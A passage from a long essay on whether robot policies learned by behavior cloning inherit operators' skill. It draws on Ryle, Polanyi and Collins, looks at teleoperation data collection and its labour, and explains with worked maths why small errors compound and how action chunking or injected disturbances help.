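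Ryle distinguishes drill, which produces habits, from training, which produces skills. A recruit learns to hold his rifle at the slope by repeating the same motions until they are automatic. To learn marksmanship or map-reading, he needs criticism and examples that develop his own judgment. A boy can learn chess without hearing any rules, by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they reject.

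Plain behavior cloning is closer to what Ryle calls drill than to training, although engineers use the word "training" for it. The network gets the same recordings repeatedly and is corrected only toward the recorded action. No one rejects a move that it made on the table. But a clone can respond differently to shirts that lie differently, which isn't quite what Ryle expected of drill. He assumed that each method of teaching produces its own kind of result, and this may not hold for a large network.

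Ryle's description of intelligent practice raises a separate problem. Suppose a robot folds twenty shirts in a stiff new fabric. A person would probably fold the twentieth better than the first. If the policy's parameters stay fixed after training and it keeps no memory from one shirt to the next, its earlier attempts can't improve the later ones. The policy may correct itself within a fold, but by Ryle's test it might still have something closer to a very flexible habit than a skill. The test seems a little harsh, since a tired laundry worker may not improve over twenty shirts either, though she could if she tried.

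### Rules the master does not know

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gives the best reason to think that imitation can pass on a skill. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that people know how to ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and may ride well even with a wrong idea of how they do it. He called this tacit knowledge. If skills depend on rules that no one can state, teaching by explanation alone will leave something out.

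Polanyi's remedy was apprenticeship. He writes in *Personal Knowledge*, quoted in Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, that an apprentice who watches a master at work picks up the rules of the craft without noticing, including rules the master could not state. He adds, in the longer extract in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, that only someone who surrenders uncritically to imitating another person can absorb these hidden rules. The apprentice has to trust the master's methods before she can tell why they work.

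This is encouraging for cloning. An operator may always loosen her grip slightly before she turns the cloth, without knowing that she does it or that it prevents a wrinkle. She couldn't have told a programmer about it, but it is in the recordings, and a network trained to match her movements can pick it up because it copies them uncritically.

Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, takes the parallel further. For Polanyi, a person recognizes a face by relying on many clues without attending to each one, and she loses sight of the whole face if she concentrates on them one by one. Lowney sees a similar structure in a neural network, which combines many inputs that mean little on their own, in ways its programmers can't easily put into words. He also compares backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its error, to the way a martial artist's body gradually gets a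 movement right. His example is a brown belt who, after months of following instructions, finally gets the power of his hips into a punch.

The comparison is weaker for behavior cloning than for some other ways of training. The brown belt improves by throwing punches, and he can feel when one lands well. A clone can reach a very low error on the recordings without ever moving a robot. Polanyi's apprentice also emulates the master's *efforts*. She tries to do what he is trying to do, so when his hand slips, she doesn't copy the slip. Behavior cloning doesn't filter out the slip unless engineers remove it from the data or most of the other examples go against it. Polanyi's account still makes it plausible that a clone inherits responses that no one could have programmed. His apprentice also learns how to recover and what counts as doing well, but she learns these partly by practicing, and his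 account doesn't show that watching alone would have been enough.

### What copying behavior can reproduce

In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch (1998) ask which actions a machine could copy. They call an action mimeomorphic if one can copy it by reproducing its visible behavior, such as swinging a golf club or dialing a telephone number. An action is polimorphic if the right behavior depends on the social context, such as writing a love letter. Someone who sent the same letter to everyone, or to the same person every week, would not be writing love letters properly. The same behavior can also amount to different actions. Collins points out that a person who signs her name may be paying a bill, finishing a declaration of love or surrendering her country.

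Collins applies the distinction to Polanyi's bicycle. Balancing is mimeomorphic, and engineers have built machines that do it. Human cyclists balance without thinking, but Collins attributes this to the speed of human brains. On an asteroid, where a bicycle would fall very slowly, a rider could balance by following written instructions. If so, a clone can do what the coper does without inheriting the unreflective character of coping. However, Collins says that the machine "mimics" the action, because an action goes with an intention and the machine has none.

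Riding in traffic is different, because the rider has to understand local conventions, which differ between China and America. Collins thought that no foreseeable machine could do this. But as Lowney notes, cars now drive themselves through traffic to their destinations. This counts against Collins's forecast more than against the distinction itself, because a car can get by if it learns the conventions that show up regularly in how people drive, even if it doesn't understand what another driver's wave means on an unusual occasion.

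Folding a shirt contains both kinds of action. Pressing a crease flat is mimeomorphic. Spreading out a crumpled shirt probably is too, although the movements vary enormously from one heap to the next, because the variation comes from the cloth and knowledge of society would not help. *Ways of Going On* (Collins et al., 1997) warns against confusing actions that are hard to mechanize because they are physically complicated with those that require socialization. A robot that fails on crumpled shirts fails because the task is physically complicated. Even so, copying the behavior can't mean replaying it. A bicycle that repeated a rider's recorded movements would soon fall over, so even a mimeomorphic action may require recovery.

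The social part of folding a shirt is deciding whether and how to fold it. A shop assistant folds a shirt so that the collar shows, a traveler folds it small, and a parent who finds a stain puts it in the wash. A widow may not want anyone to touch her husband's shirts. Hugging Face's operators agreed on one way of folding before they recorded, and someone else had already decided that the shirts needed folding. These decisions removed most of the social judgment from the task, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether the robot had inherited it.

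### Evidence that would decide

A video of a robot folding a shirt is evidence that its movements look skilled, but a replayed recording could produce the same video. To test whether the policy responds to the scene as the operator would, engineers can compare its actions with the operator's on recordings left out of training. They should also change the scene. The gripper should follow the sleeve if they move it, but should go where it went before if they only change the color of the table.

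Testing recovery requires letting the robot run until it makes a mistake by itself. The experimenters then have to search the operators' recordings for similar mistakes, since datasets such as Hugging Face's include failed attempts and corrections. If the robot frees a tangled sleeve in a way that an operator showed many times, it has inherited a response. Freeing one from a tangle unlike any in the data would be much better evidence of recovery, but a single success could be luck. Ryle says that to tell a marksman from a man who got lucky, one has to see more shots, preferably with a stronger wind and a moving target. A folding robot would similarly need more trials, with other fabrics and tables and with someone occasionally tugging at the shirt.

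The clearest evidence that a robot is following a standard would come from cases where it behaves differently from its operators. Suppose every operator left the shirt collar slightly crooked and all the recordings end there. A clone that also leaves the collar crooked has matched its demonstrators perfectly. If it straightened the collar, and did so for different shirts and different kinds of crookedness, it would be acting on something other than similarity to them. The experimenters would still need to find out where this response came from, because a policy that began as a general model might have inherited it from other people's demonstrations.

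Engineers can also supply a standard from outside, as Hugging Face did when it weighted the training data by progress. But that weighting happened during training, and it only favored some of the operators' movements over others. To show that the folding policy has a standard of its own, someone would have to find a process inside it that tracks how well the fold is going, interfere with that process, and see whether the robot stops correcting its folds.

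## The operator's skill and what the recording keeps of it

Hugging Face's operators already knew how to fold a T-shirt, but they needed hours of practice to do it smoothly with the robot. They had to pinch cloth with two-jawed grippers instead of their fingers and learn where the arms could not reach. A policy cloned from them can learn only from this skill of folding through a robot, which differs from the skill they use to fold laundry by hand. The recordings it learns from also leave out much of what the operators sensed and intended.

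### Learning to act through a robot

*Skillful coping with and through technologies* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) discusses an example Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty. A blind man notices his cane when he runs his hand along it, but when he uses it to find his way, he stops noticing the cane and its pressure on his palm and attends to whatever the tip touches. The cane has become "a transparent access to objects". People notice a tool again when it fails, such as when a computer crashes.

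Zheng Zheng, a 26-year-old who teleoperates robots in Beijing, describes something similar. Zheng is one of five data workers who talk about the job in TMTPost's (钛媒体) *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026; roughly, "For 120 yuan a day, I'm a 'teacher' to robots"). After months of practice, Zheng had a "feel" for the machine. The arms have a limited range, so some movements fail with an ordinary reach but work backhanded. A slightly wrong wrist angle can spoil a task that looks easy. Zheng said no one could learn this from the documentation alone. The worst moments came when the machine itself became the problem, because a cable had worked loose or the network had dropped.

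Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, measured the gap between novice and expert operators. Eighteen novices and four experts controlled a simulated five-fingered robot hand by moving their own hand in front of a tracking device, and had 19 seconds to put a mug in a box. The novices first practiced for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. Even so, those who saw the robot hand in its real shape succeeded in only 53% of 100 trials, compared with 90% for the experts. The experts also rotated the wrist more than a third less on the way to the box.

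Other novices saw only eleven floating points, placed at the hand's fingertips and joints. When the points on the thumb and index finger were colored and grew brighter near the mug, novices succeeded in 73.5% of trials and reported a lower workload. Operators can apparently act through a hand without seeing anything that looks like one. This fits earlier findings, which Yamaguchi and colleagues cite, that people can feel embodied in a swarm of separate robots and that the feeling depends on more than a realistic appearance. But their own experiment didn't measure whether the novices felt the hand was theirs. It also had only six novices per group, and the brightness may have helped simply by signaling contact.

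Potter mentions accidents in which operators forget that they are controlling a robot and suddenly move in a way it can't handle. They may forget because the robot has become transparent to them, like the cane, or they may just be inattentive.

How often the robot's arms update also affects the operator's performance. In a small study with the ALOHA rig, *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* compared arms that followed the operator 50 times a second with arms that did so only five times a second. At the lower rate, six participants took 33 seconds instead of 20 to thread a zip tie, and 16 instead of 10 to separate two plastic cups. Both tasks need millimeter precision, so the participants had to keep correcting their movements by sight, and slow updates made this harder.

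Operators also sometimes move slowly on purpose. *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) reports that its ALOHA operators did this to get more precise movements and better data. Teleoperation skill can also fade. In *How Surgeons Master Robots*, Nandi (2026) cites research which found that how well surgeons retain the skill depends on the complexity of the task.

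### The working day

Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day teleoperating a robot to pour the same cup of coffee, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). Zheng works 45 minutes at a time with 15-minute breaks, mostly folding towels and boxes. An easy task can yield 200 recordings in an afternoon, while a hard one, such as stuffing a soft pillow into its case, can take a week.

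Xiao Sun, a 22-year-old in Shanxi province, collected data with a pair of handheld grippers rather than a robot. To earn 120 yuan for an eight-hour shift, Sun had to deliver at least three hours of valid footage, with 85% of it passing review. Reviewers rejected clips with nonstandard movements, unclear pictures or poor lighting. The company also wanted variety, so Sun had to fold different garments in different rooms and keep thinking of new angles. Sun compared the job to tightening screws in a factory and quit after a month with sore shoulders, wrists and neck. Song Yu, who runs a collection team in Jiangsu province, said that the team's headsets weigh about half a kilogram and that some people left because of dizziness.

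Paid teleoperation is an odd setting for the emotional involvement that Dreyfus thought experts need. A worker on a quota cares about whether the clip passes, and Sun noticed that some careless movements passed. But Zheng was proud to see a robot fold several towels in a row, and suggested easier methods to the company when the prescribed steps felt awkward. We can't assume that all recorded movements come from absorbed experts, or that paid repetition rules out absorption.

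The rules also affect which movements get into the data. When a thin garment slipped out of the grippers, Sun had to start the recording again. At home, Sun would have picked it up and carried on. A dataset collected under this rule contains many clean folds and few examples of anyone dealing with dropped cloth. Hugging Face's dataset, by contrast, includes failed attempts and corrections. Operators' habits also get into the data. Zheng sometimes closes the gripper on nothing, and noticed a similar twitch in the trained robot.

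### What force feedback changes

Most people fold cloth partly by touch, but Potter notes that teleoperators often get no tactile feedback. Some rigs restore part of it with motors in the leader arms, which push back against the operator's hand when the robot meets resistance. *FACTR* (2025) reports that force feedback improved the task completion rate by 64.7% and ease of use by 83.3% in a user study of one such rig.

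Better performance by the operator need not mean a better clone. *ACE-F* (2025) compared policies trained on data collected with and without feedback, and the policies trained on feedback data did better in every task. Feedback let operators regulate how hard they pressed when wiping a table, and when stacking objects it let them use contact to judge depth, which is hard to see on a screen. In the lifting task, operators did about equally well with and without feedback and were only slightly faster with it, yet the policy trained on the feedback data did much better. The operators may have used the bump against the table as a cue for when to close the gripper. If so, they would have closed it at a more regular point, which would be easier for a policy to learn.

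Feedback through the hand doesn't always help, however. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) used it to tell people when their movements exceeded what the robot could do, rather than to let them feel contact. In one comparison, people who got only these haptic cues stayed within the robot's limits better than people who got visual cues, but they moved less consistently, and policies trained on their data succeeded less often. Combining the two kinds of cue gave the best policies. A signal that helps operators stay within the robot's limits can therefore make the data worse if they respond to it differently each time.

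### What the recording contains

*VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality system that logs much the same things as ALOHA and Hugging Face's rig. The table compares what such systems log with what an operator may rely on.

| Signal | In a typical recording? | Trace that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Yes | |
| Robot's joint positions | Yes | |
| Operator's commands | Yes | |
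| Contact force | Only in some rigs | Gap between commanded and actual position |
| Texture and slip | Rarely | Cloth visibly moving in the gripper |
| Muscle effort | No | Speed and smoothness of the movement |
| Gaze | No | The place the gripper goes next |
| Purpose | As a short written instruction at most | How the episodes end |
| Sense that something is going wrong | No | A pause, a slower approach, a second grasp |

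Some of these signals are missing because the operator never had them. Without force feedback, she can't feel the weave of the shirt through the robot, so that sensation can't guide her. Teleoperation itself cuts her off from some of her ordinary skill. Her purpose and her unease about a bad grip do guide her, but the network is trained only on their effects, which may include a pause before a second grasp.

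She may also see things that the policy can't. If she stands beside the robot, she can lean over to look under a sleeve that hides the collar from every camera. Her next movement makes sense given what she saw, but it may look arbitrary in the recorded images. The more often this happens, the harder it is for a network to predict her actions, however skilled she is.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the effect of giving the operator and the policy the same cues. One policy took in a cloud of three-dimensional points from a depth camera and the robot's joint positions. Another took in the points on the robot hand that some of the novices had seen, plus two points on the mug. With demonstrations from novices who had seen the thumb and index finger highlighted, the success rate within 400 steps was 46.3% for the first policy and 57.3% for the second. With demonstrations from novices who had seen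 all eleven points highlighted, the two rates barely differed, so sharing the points was not enough by itself. The networks also differed in design, and each group had only six people, so the experiment supports choosing the operator's view and the policy's inputs together but doesn't show exactly why this helps.

Some systems also drop the moments when the operator loses control. The program in VR-DAgger pauses recording when the operator's tracked hand and the robot's are more than 15 centimeters apart on average. This excludes commands the robot couldn't carry out, but it may also exclude some of the operator's efforts to regain control.

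### How a position can record a force

The most subtle item in the inventory is the gap between the leader and follower arms, which stands in for a force sensor in ALOHA's recordings. A simplified example with a single joint shows how this works. Call the leader's angle $q_L$ and the follower's angle $q_F$. The follower's motor turns toward the leader's angle with a torque of about

$$\tau = k\,(q_L - q_F),$$

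where $k$ is the stiffness that the engineers have set. The real controller also responds to how fast the gap changes and how long it lasts. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 newton-meters per degree and the gripper is 0.4 meters from the joint.

1. The operator lowers the gripper onto a crease. Both joints are at 26 degrees, so the gap is zero and the gripper rests on the cloth without pressing.
2. She moves the leader on to 30 degrees. The table stops the follower at 26, which leaves a gap of 4 degrees. The torque is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ newton-meters, and the gripper presses with $2 / 0.4 = 5$ newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram.
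3. The computer logs 26 degrees and the camera images as the observation, and 30 degrees as the action.
4. In training, the network learns to output 30 when the follower is at 26 and the images show the gripper on a crease.
5. When the policy runs by itself, it outputs 30. The table stops the arm again, and the motor presses with the same 5 newtons.

If the computer had logged the follower's angle as the action, the policy would have learned to output 26, and the gripper would have rested on the crease without flattening it.

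The policy can reproduce the push without a direct measure of how hard the arm is pressing, because its input includes the follower's position but not the gap. If the shirt lies on a padded ironing board at the same height as the table, the follower may sink into the padding until it reaches 28 degrees. A command of 30 then leaves a gap of only 2 degrees, which produces half the force. A person pressing with her own hand would feel the padding give and push further. The policy could adjust only if the difference showed in the images and it had learned how to respond. In a rig without force feedback, the operator didn't feel the 5 newtons either. She had learned from the look of the crease how far past the table to push.

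The gap also arises when the follower lags during fast movement through the air or sags a little under a heavy object. The force that a given gap produces depends on the stiffness of the motors. *Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators* (2025) gives a related reason to expect worse results from policies that do not output force: they run under a different control system from the one used to collect the data. In that study, a single operator demonstrated all the tasks with force feedback.

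Engineers can instead record force explicitly and give it to the policy. In *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2025) added force information to the inputs of policies for a Franka arm and found that this improved success on most tasks. But a policy may not use force information, even when the operator had it and the computer recorded it. *FACTR* found that a policy can rely so heavily on images that it ignores the force readings, and introduced a training schedule to counteract this.

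### Robot, handheld gripper or head camera

Teleoperation is one of several ways to record people's skills for robots. A worker can also do the task directly while holding a pair of instrumented grippers, or work with her bare hands while wearing a camera on her head or chest. Neither method needs a robot, so both are cheaper and easier to use in many homes. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) describes the Chinese industry as mobilizing large populations for data collection. Li Zhe washed dishes and labeled parcels for the cameras in Guangzhou for months without seeing a robot.

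A person using handheld grippers can feel the cloth pull and the jaws hit the table, but she still has to adapt to the tool. Workers told TMTPost that the grippers were clumsy and weighed about half a kilogram each. The recording contains the gripper's path, which a robot arm may not be able to follow. Teleoperation avoids this problem because the robot has already made every recorded movement. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025), four people made 50 demonstrations with a hand-mounted device. Many of their movements stayed beyond the robot's abilities throughout when they had no visual feedback about what it could do, but they gradually adjusted when they had that feedback.

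Recording with head cameras comes closest to everyday coping, because people use their own fingers and can feel everything they touch. But the video doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes a towel. It also contains no robot commands, so engineers have to work out how the hand moved and then how a robot with a different body could achieve the same result. Methods that stay closer to how people ordinarily act leave more of this work to do before a robot can use the data. Even head-camera recordings are not quite natural, since Li had to keep the whole hand visible for a clip to count and wore a heavy glove for part of the work.

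### Which operators make good clones

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, were early to measure how much the operator matters. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators each recorded 50 demonstrations of several tasks on simulated robots. On one task, picking up a square nut and putting it on a rod, plain behavior cloning succeeded in 58.7% of trials when trained on the experienced operators' demonstrations and 22.0% when trained on the inexperienced operators'. For a network that also kept track of earlier observations, the figures were 66.0% and 39.3%.

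Clumsy demonstrations sometimes helped. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the beginners' demonstrations to those of the experienced pair, the plain policy's success fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, but the success of the network with a memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. Access to what has just happened may let a network distinguish a hesitant approach from a confident one and learn from both.

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, found that doing a task successfully is quite different from demonstrating it well, so better copers may not make better demonstrators. Their 20 novices moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips aligned with a virtual gripper shown in a headset. Ten practiced with visual cues showing a path to follow, a grasp angle and a speed limit. The other ten practiced the same amount without the cues. Everyone then recorded 30 new demonstrations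 without cues, and the researchers trained a separate policy for each person and task.

On a block-lifting task, policies cloned from people who had trained with cues went from 14% success before practice to 75% after, while the other group's went from 17% to 15%. Yet every demonstration from both groups completed the task when the researchers replayed it on the robot. Two months later, with new objects and no refresher, the cue-trained group's policies picked up fruit in 84.6% of trials, compared with 45.6% for the other group's.

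The trained group had learned to be consistent, following similar paths, grasping at similar angles and keeping a similar pace. In a simulation with scripted demonstrations, Sun and colleagues found that a policy trained on consistent demonstrations grasped successfully in 87.5% of trials. Varying the path, the angle or the timing alone reduced this to 10% or less, although every demonstration still succeeded. The ALOHA experiments gave a similar result. In simulation, a policy trained on demonstrations from a script, which does no coping, passed a cube from one arm to the other in 86% of trials, compared with 50% for a policy trained on human demonstrations.

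This is awkward for the idea that clones inherit coping, since a skilled coper is supposed to adjust to each situation. But an operator's actions can vary for different reasons. If she changes her grip because the cloth lies differently, the images differ too, and a network can learn the connection. If she changes it out of boredom, because a reviewer wants a new angle, or because she noticed something off camera, the training data pair different actions with what look like the same situations. Sun and colleagues' obstacle task, in which participants deliberately demonstrated both ways around an obstacle, supports this distinction. The policies used both routes, and the trained group's still did better, with 48.5% success against 24.5%. All of these policies learned from 60 demonstrations or fewer, so policies trained on a much larger dataset may tolerate more variety.

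Engineers can also make demonstrations easier to learn from by automating some of the operator's work. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) lets the operator trigger a preprogrammed motion where the interface makes her own movements awkward, and the policy learns when to trigger it. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), a program adjusts the operator's commands as she meshes gears. The assisted demonstrations produced better policies than the same number of successful demonstrations from direct teleoperation. Some of the fine adjustments those policies reproduce came from the program rather than the operator.

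## Why matching a demonstrator's actions can fail to give recovery from errors

A cloned policy might match the operators almost perfectly on the recorded images and still fail to recover from a small error. Suppose it stops the gripper a few millimeters short of where the operators would have stopped. The gripper closes on less cloth than they ever held, so when the arm lifts, the sleeve hangs differently and the next camera image looks unlike anything in the recordings. Training did little to determine the policy's output for such an image, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the image after that may be even less like the recordings.

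Ordinary statistical learning assumes that a trained network will be used on examples like those it learned from. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts. Errors compound when each mistake widens this shift.

### How much a rare mistake can cost

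Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on the damage a clone's errors can do. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 0 while the fold is on course and 1 while it isn't. Let $\varepsilon$ be the clone's error rate, the probability that it chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

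1. Until its first mistake, the clone has done just what the demonstrator would have done. It is therefore in a situation the demonstrator could have reached, and the error rate $\varepsilon$ still applies.
2. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$.
3. After that mistake, the error rate no longer tells an engineer anything about the clone. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$.
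4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$.

If $J$ is the expected total cost of a policy, $\hat\pi$ the clone and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

Suppose a fold takes 200 steps and the clone errs once in a thousand steps. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the chance of a run with no mistakes is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. But the bound on the extra loss is $200^2 \times 0.001 = 40$, equal to a fifth of the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected loss would be only $200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$.

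If the clone's mistakes are equally likely at every step and each one ruins the rest of the run, the average loss is about 19 steps, because a late mistake affects few steps. The average reaches 40 only if the clone makes all its mistakes on the first step, going wrong there in 20% of runs and losing all 200 steps in each of those runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point to an example of this sort in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, so no one can improve the bound without further assumptions.

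The most pessimistic part of the argument is that a mistake may ruin everything after it. If a demonstrator could quickly recover from the clone's mistakes, the extra cost could grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. This also requires the clone to have a low error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, which DAgger, a method of teaching by correction, is meant to achieve.

### What a steady hand leaves out of the data

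Counting mistakes works for tasks with a few distinct options. A joint angle is continuous, so a cloned policy nearly always gets it slightly wrong, and it matters more whether the deviation shrinks or grows.

Imagine an operator who uses a robot's finger to push a box across a table. If the finger is slightly off center, the box turns and the finger slides further off. Let $x_t$ be the finger's distance from the center at step $t$, and $u_t$ the operator's sideways correction. In a simple model,

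$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t .$$

Without corrections, a 1 mm deviation grows to $1.2^{30} \approx 237$ mm in 30 steps, and the finger would have slid off most boxes by then. A skilled operator moves the finger back by 0.7 times the deviation, so each step leaves $1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5$ of it. Her 1 mm deviation shrinks to about 0.03 mm in five steps, which is too small for anyone to see in a camera image.

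Suppose we train a clone on her recordings. If her deviations are typically 0.1 mm, her corrections are typically 0.07 mm. A clone that never corrects will typically differ from her by only 0.07 mm, so it will look excellent on held-out recordings. On the robot, however, its first 1 mm error will grow to 24 cm. To make deviations shrink, a clone has to correct by between 0.2 and 2.2 times their size, but it is hard to tell from the recordings whether a clone does this.

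Recordings of skilled demonstrators therefore contain little evidence of how they correct errors. Dreyfus's expert senses small departures from the best position and corrects them at once, so a recording of her contains hardly any departures. A clumsier operator strays further and more often, which gives a network larger corrections to learn from. Data collection rules can remove these corrections too, as when Xiao Sun had to restart a recording because a garment had slipped.

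### Trouble in stable systems

A box pushed by one finger is unstable, because deviations grow if no one corrects them. Many other systems are stable, meaning that deviations fade by themselves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that cloning can fail even in stable systems.

At the core of their proof is a pair of systems that a learner can't tell apart. The state of each consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and the controller can push on both, with pushes $u_p$ and $u_q$. With one choice of constants, the next values in what can be called the drifting system are

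$$p' = 1.2p + 0.3q + u_p, \qquad q' = -0.3p + 0.6q + u_q ,$$

and in the flipping system they are

$$p' = -0.95p + 0.3q + u_p, \qquad q' = 0.6q + u_q .$$

If the controller does nothing, $p$ and $q$ return to zero in both systems. Every demonstration starts with $p = 0$, and the expert keeps it there by choosing $u_p = -0.3q$, which cancels the effect of $q$ on $p$. The recordings from the two systems are identical. The two experts know how to correct a nonzero $p$, and would do so in opposite directions, but they never need to.

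A clone that copies these recordings will output $u_p = -0.3q + ap$, where $a$ is its response to a deviation in $p$. The data contain no information about $a$. With this action, $p' = (1.2 + a)p$ in the drifting system and $p' = (-0.95 + a)p$ in the flipping system. Deviations shrink in the drifting system only if $a$ lies between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$, and in the flipping system only if it lies between $-0.05$ and $1.95$, so no value of $a$ shrinks them in both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, deviations grow by 7.5% a step in either system, or almost ninefold in 30 steps.

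Doing nothing would have been safe, but then the clone wouldn't have copied the expert. When it copies her, it cancels the influence of $q$ on $p$ that kept the drifting system stable, but it doesn't learn the correction she would use instead.

The full theorem covers any method that returns a smooth policy, one whose actions change gradually with the situation, provided any randomness in the policy is the same in every situation. For each such method, there is a stable system and an expert for which the error in operation can grow as $1.05^H$ times the best achievable error on the recordings, where $H$ is the number of steps. Over 200 steps that factor is about 17,000, though the theorem also caps the error. The result holds however the method uses the recordings, even if the engineers give it a measure of success.

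Simchowitz and colleagues show a worse result for systems that may be unstable. The error can grow as $2^H$, up to a ceiling, for any non-interactive method, which learns from the recordings without trying anything out or asking the expert. Memory and randomness don't help in the worst case.

They also trained policies on a simulated version of their hard stable system. As training with squared error continued, the clone matched the expert more closely on held-out data but performed worse when it controlled the system. Purely random actions beat all the learned policies in the long run, because the system kept recovering from them. This case is artificial, but it shows that closer imitation can come with worse performance. On real robots, Allshire and colleagues found that closeness to the operators correlated with success.

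### Acting without looking

The theorem about stable systems applies to a policy that responds smoothly to each new observation. Common engineering practices, such as executing actions in chunks, depart from this. In the drifting and flipping systems, the clone's repeated responses to $p$ cause the harm. The clone doesn't respond to $p$ during a chunk, so the system has time to settle.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing actions in chunks can remove the exponential growth in error. If the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the error in operation stays within a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the task. This guarantee requires the robot to execute each chunk without looking again, so it doesn't cover policies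 that predict many actions but execute only the first.

Robot arms often come close to meeting the stability condition because a low-level controller pulls the joints toward the commanded position. According to the analysis in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026), the stiffness engineers choose for this controller changes how much the robot's motion amplifies the clone's errors.

Executing actions in chunks is an odd remedy if the aim is skillful coping, because the clone does better by responding to its situation less often. Any correction within a chunk comes from the motors and the table.

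In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether action chunking helps because the clone makes fewer decisions. They built delayed policies, which compute a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated household tasks, single-step policies succeeded in 68.9% of trials, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. Delayed policies make as many decisions as single-step ones, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking helps on these tasks.

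The proposed explanation is that an older observation has had less time to drift away from the training data. In a worst-case analysis of smooth systems, a single-step clone's error can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while using chunks or delays of $k$ steps reduces this to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. With $H = 30$ and $k = 10$, the factor falls from about a billion to 1,331.

Delays also help a clone imitate human pauses. When the demonstrators opened a drawer, they often paused briefly at the handle before pulling. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a policy given only the current observation can't determine how long the pause has lasted and tends to move too early. A delayed policy can time its movement using an observation made before the pause.

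Delay explains only part of the advantage of chunked policies over single-step ones. On a task of hanging a tool on a frame, single-step policies succeeded in 28.0% of trials, delayed policies in 51.6%, and chunked policies in 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier moments, and the errors in those predictions partly cancel.

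### Randomness and memory

A policy can also fall outside the theorem about stable systems by randomizing differently in different situations. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a deviation that grows by a known factor at each step and may or may not change sides. If the factor is 1.2, the policy pushes by 1.2 times the deviation in a direction chosen by coin toss. Half the time this cancels the deviation exactly, and otherwise the deviation becomes 2.4 times as large. After five steps the chance that any deviation remains is 1 in 32, but any that remains is about 80 times its original size.

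A generative policy can in principle behave like this, since its randomness can depend on the observation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that one kind, a diffusion policy, did better than squared-error cloning on their hard system. But they also proved that errors still compound seriously for a broad class of smooth random policies, mostly through rare, large failures.

Real generative policies probably don't choose at random between opposite corrections. If they did, averaging a policy's samples, as Pan and colleagues did, should have ruined its performance, because the corrections would cancel out. Their multi-step policies were also more likely to produce a plausible action when the observation was unfamiliar. This could help a robot recover from an error, though not every plausible action would.

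A more lifelike solution is to give the policy memory. In the example of the deviation that may change sides, a policy that remembers its last push and what followed can work out which system it is in and correct accordingly from then on. A person does something similar when she nudges an unfamiliar object to see how it moves. But Lazzati and colleagues note that policies that take in a long history usually perform poorly in practice. They think this is because the recordings cover few of the many possible histories.

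### Demonstrations that go slightly wrong

The most direct remedy is to record the missing corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that with simple behavior cloning, errors compound only to a limited extent, even in a system that would be unstable without the expert, if the situations the expert encounters are sufficiently spread out, the expert can bring the system back from disturbances, and the policies are smooth. The first condition roughly means that the recordings must cover the area around the expert's path in every direction, not just the path itself.

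Zhang and colleagues studied a way to produce such data. While the expert acts, a computer adds small random disturbances to the commands that the robot executes, but records the actions the expert intended. In the example of the pushed box, after a random nudge of 1 mm, the operator would correct by 0.7 times the resulting deviation. A clone trained on many such corrections would have good evidence for correcting by about that fraction.

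The disturbances can be equally strong in all directions, because the system amplifies them most in the directions where a clone's errors would also grow most. The recordings therefore show the expert's corrections where the clone needs them. Zhang and colleagues mix these recordings with undisturbed ones because disturbances also shift the average path, and a clone trained only on disturbed runs can learn the shifted path.

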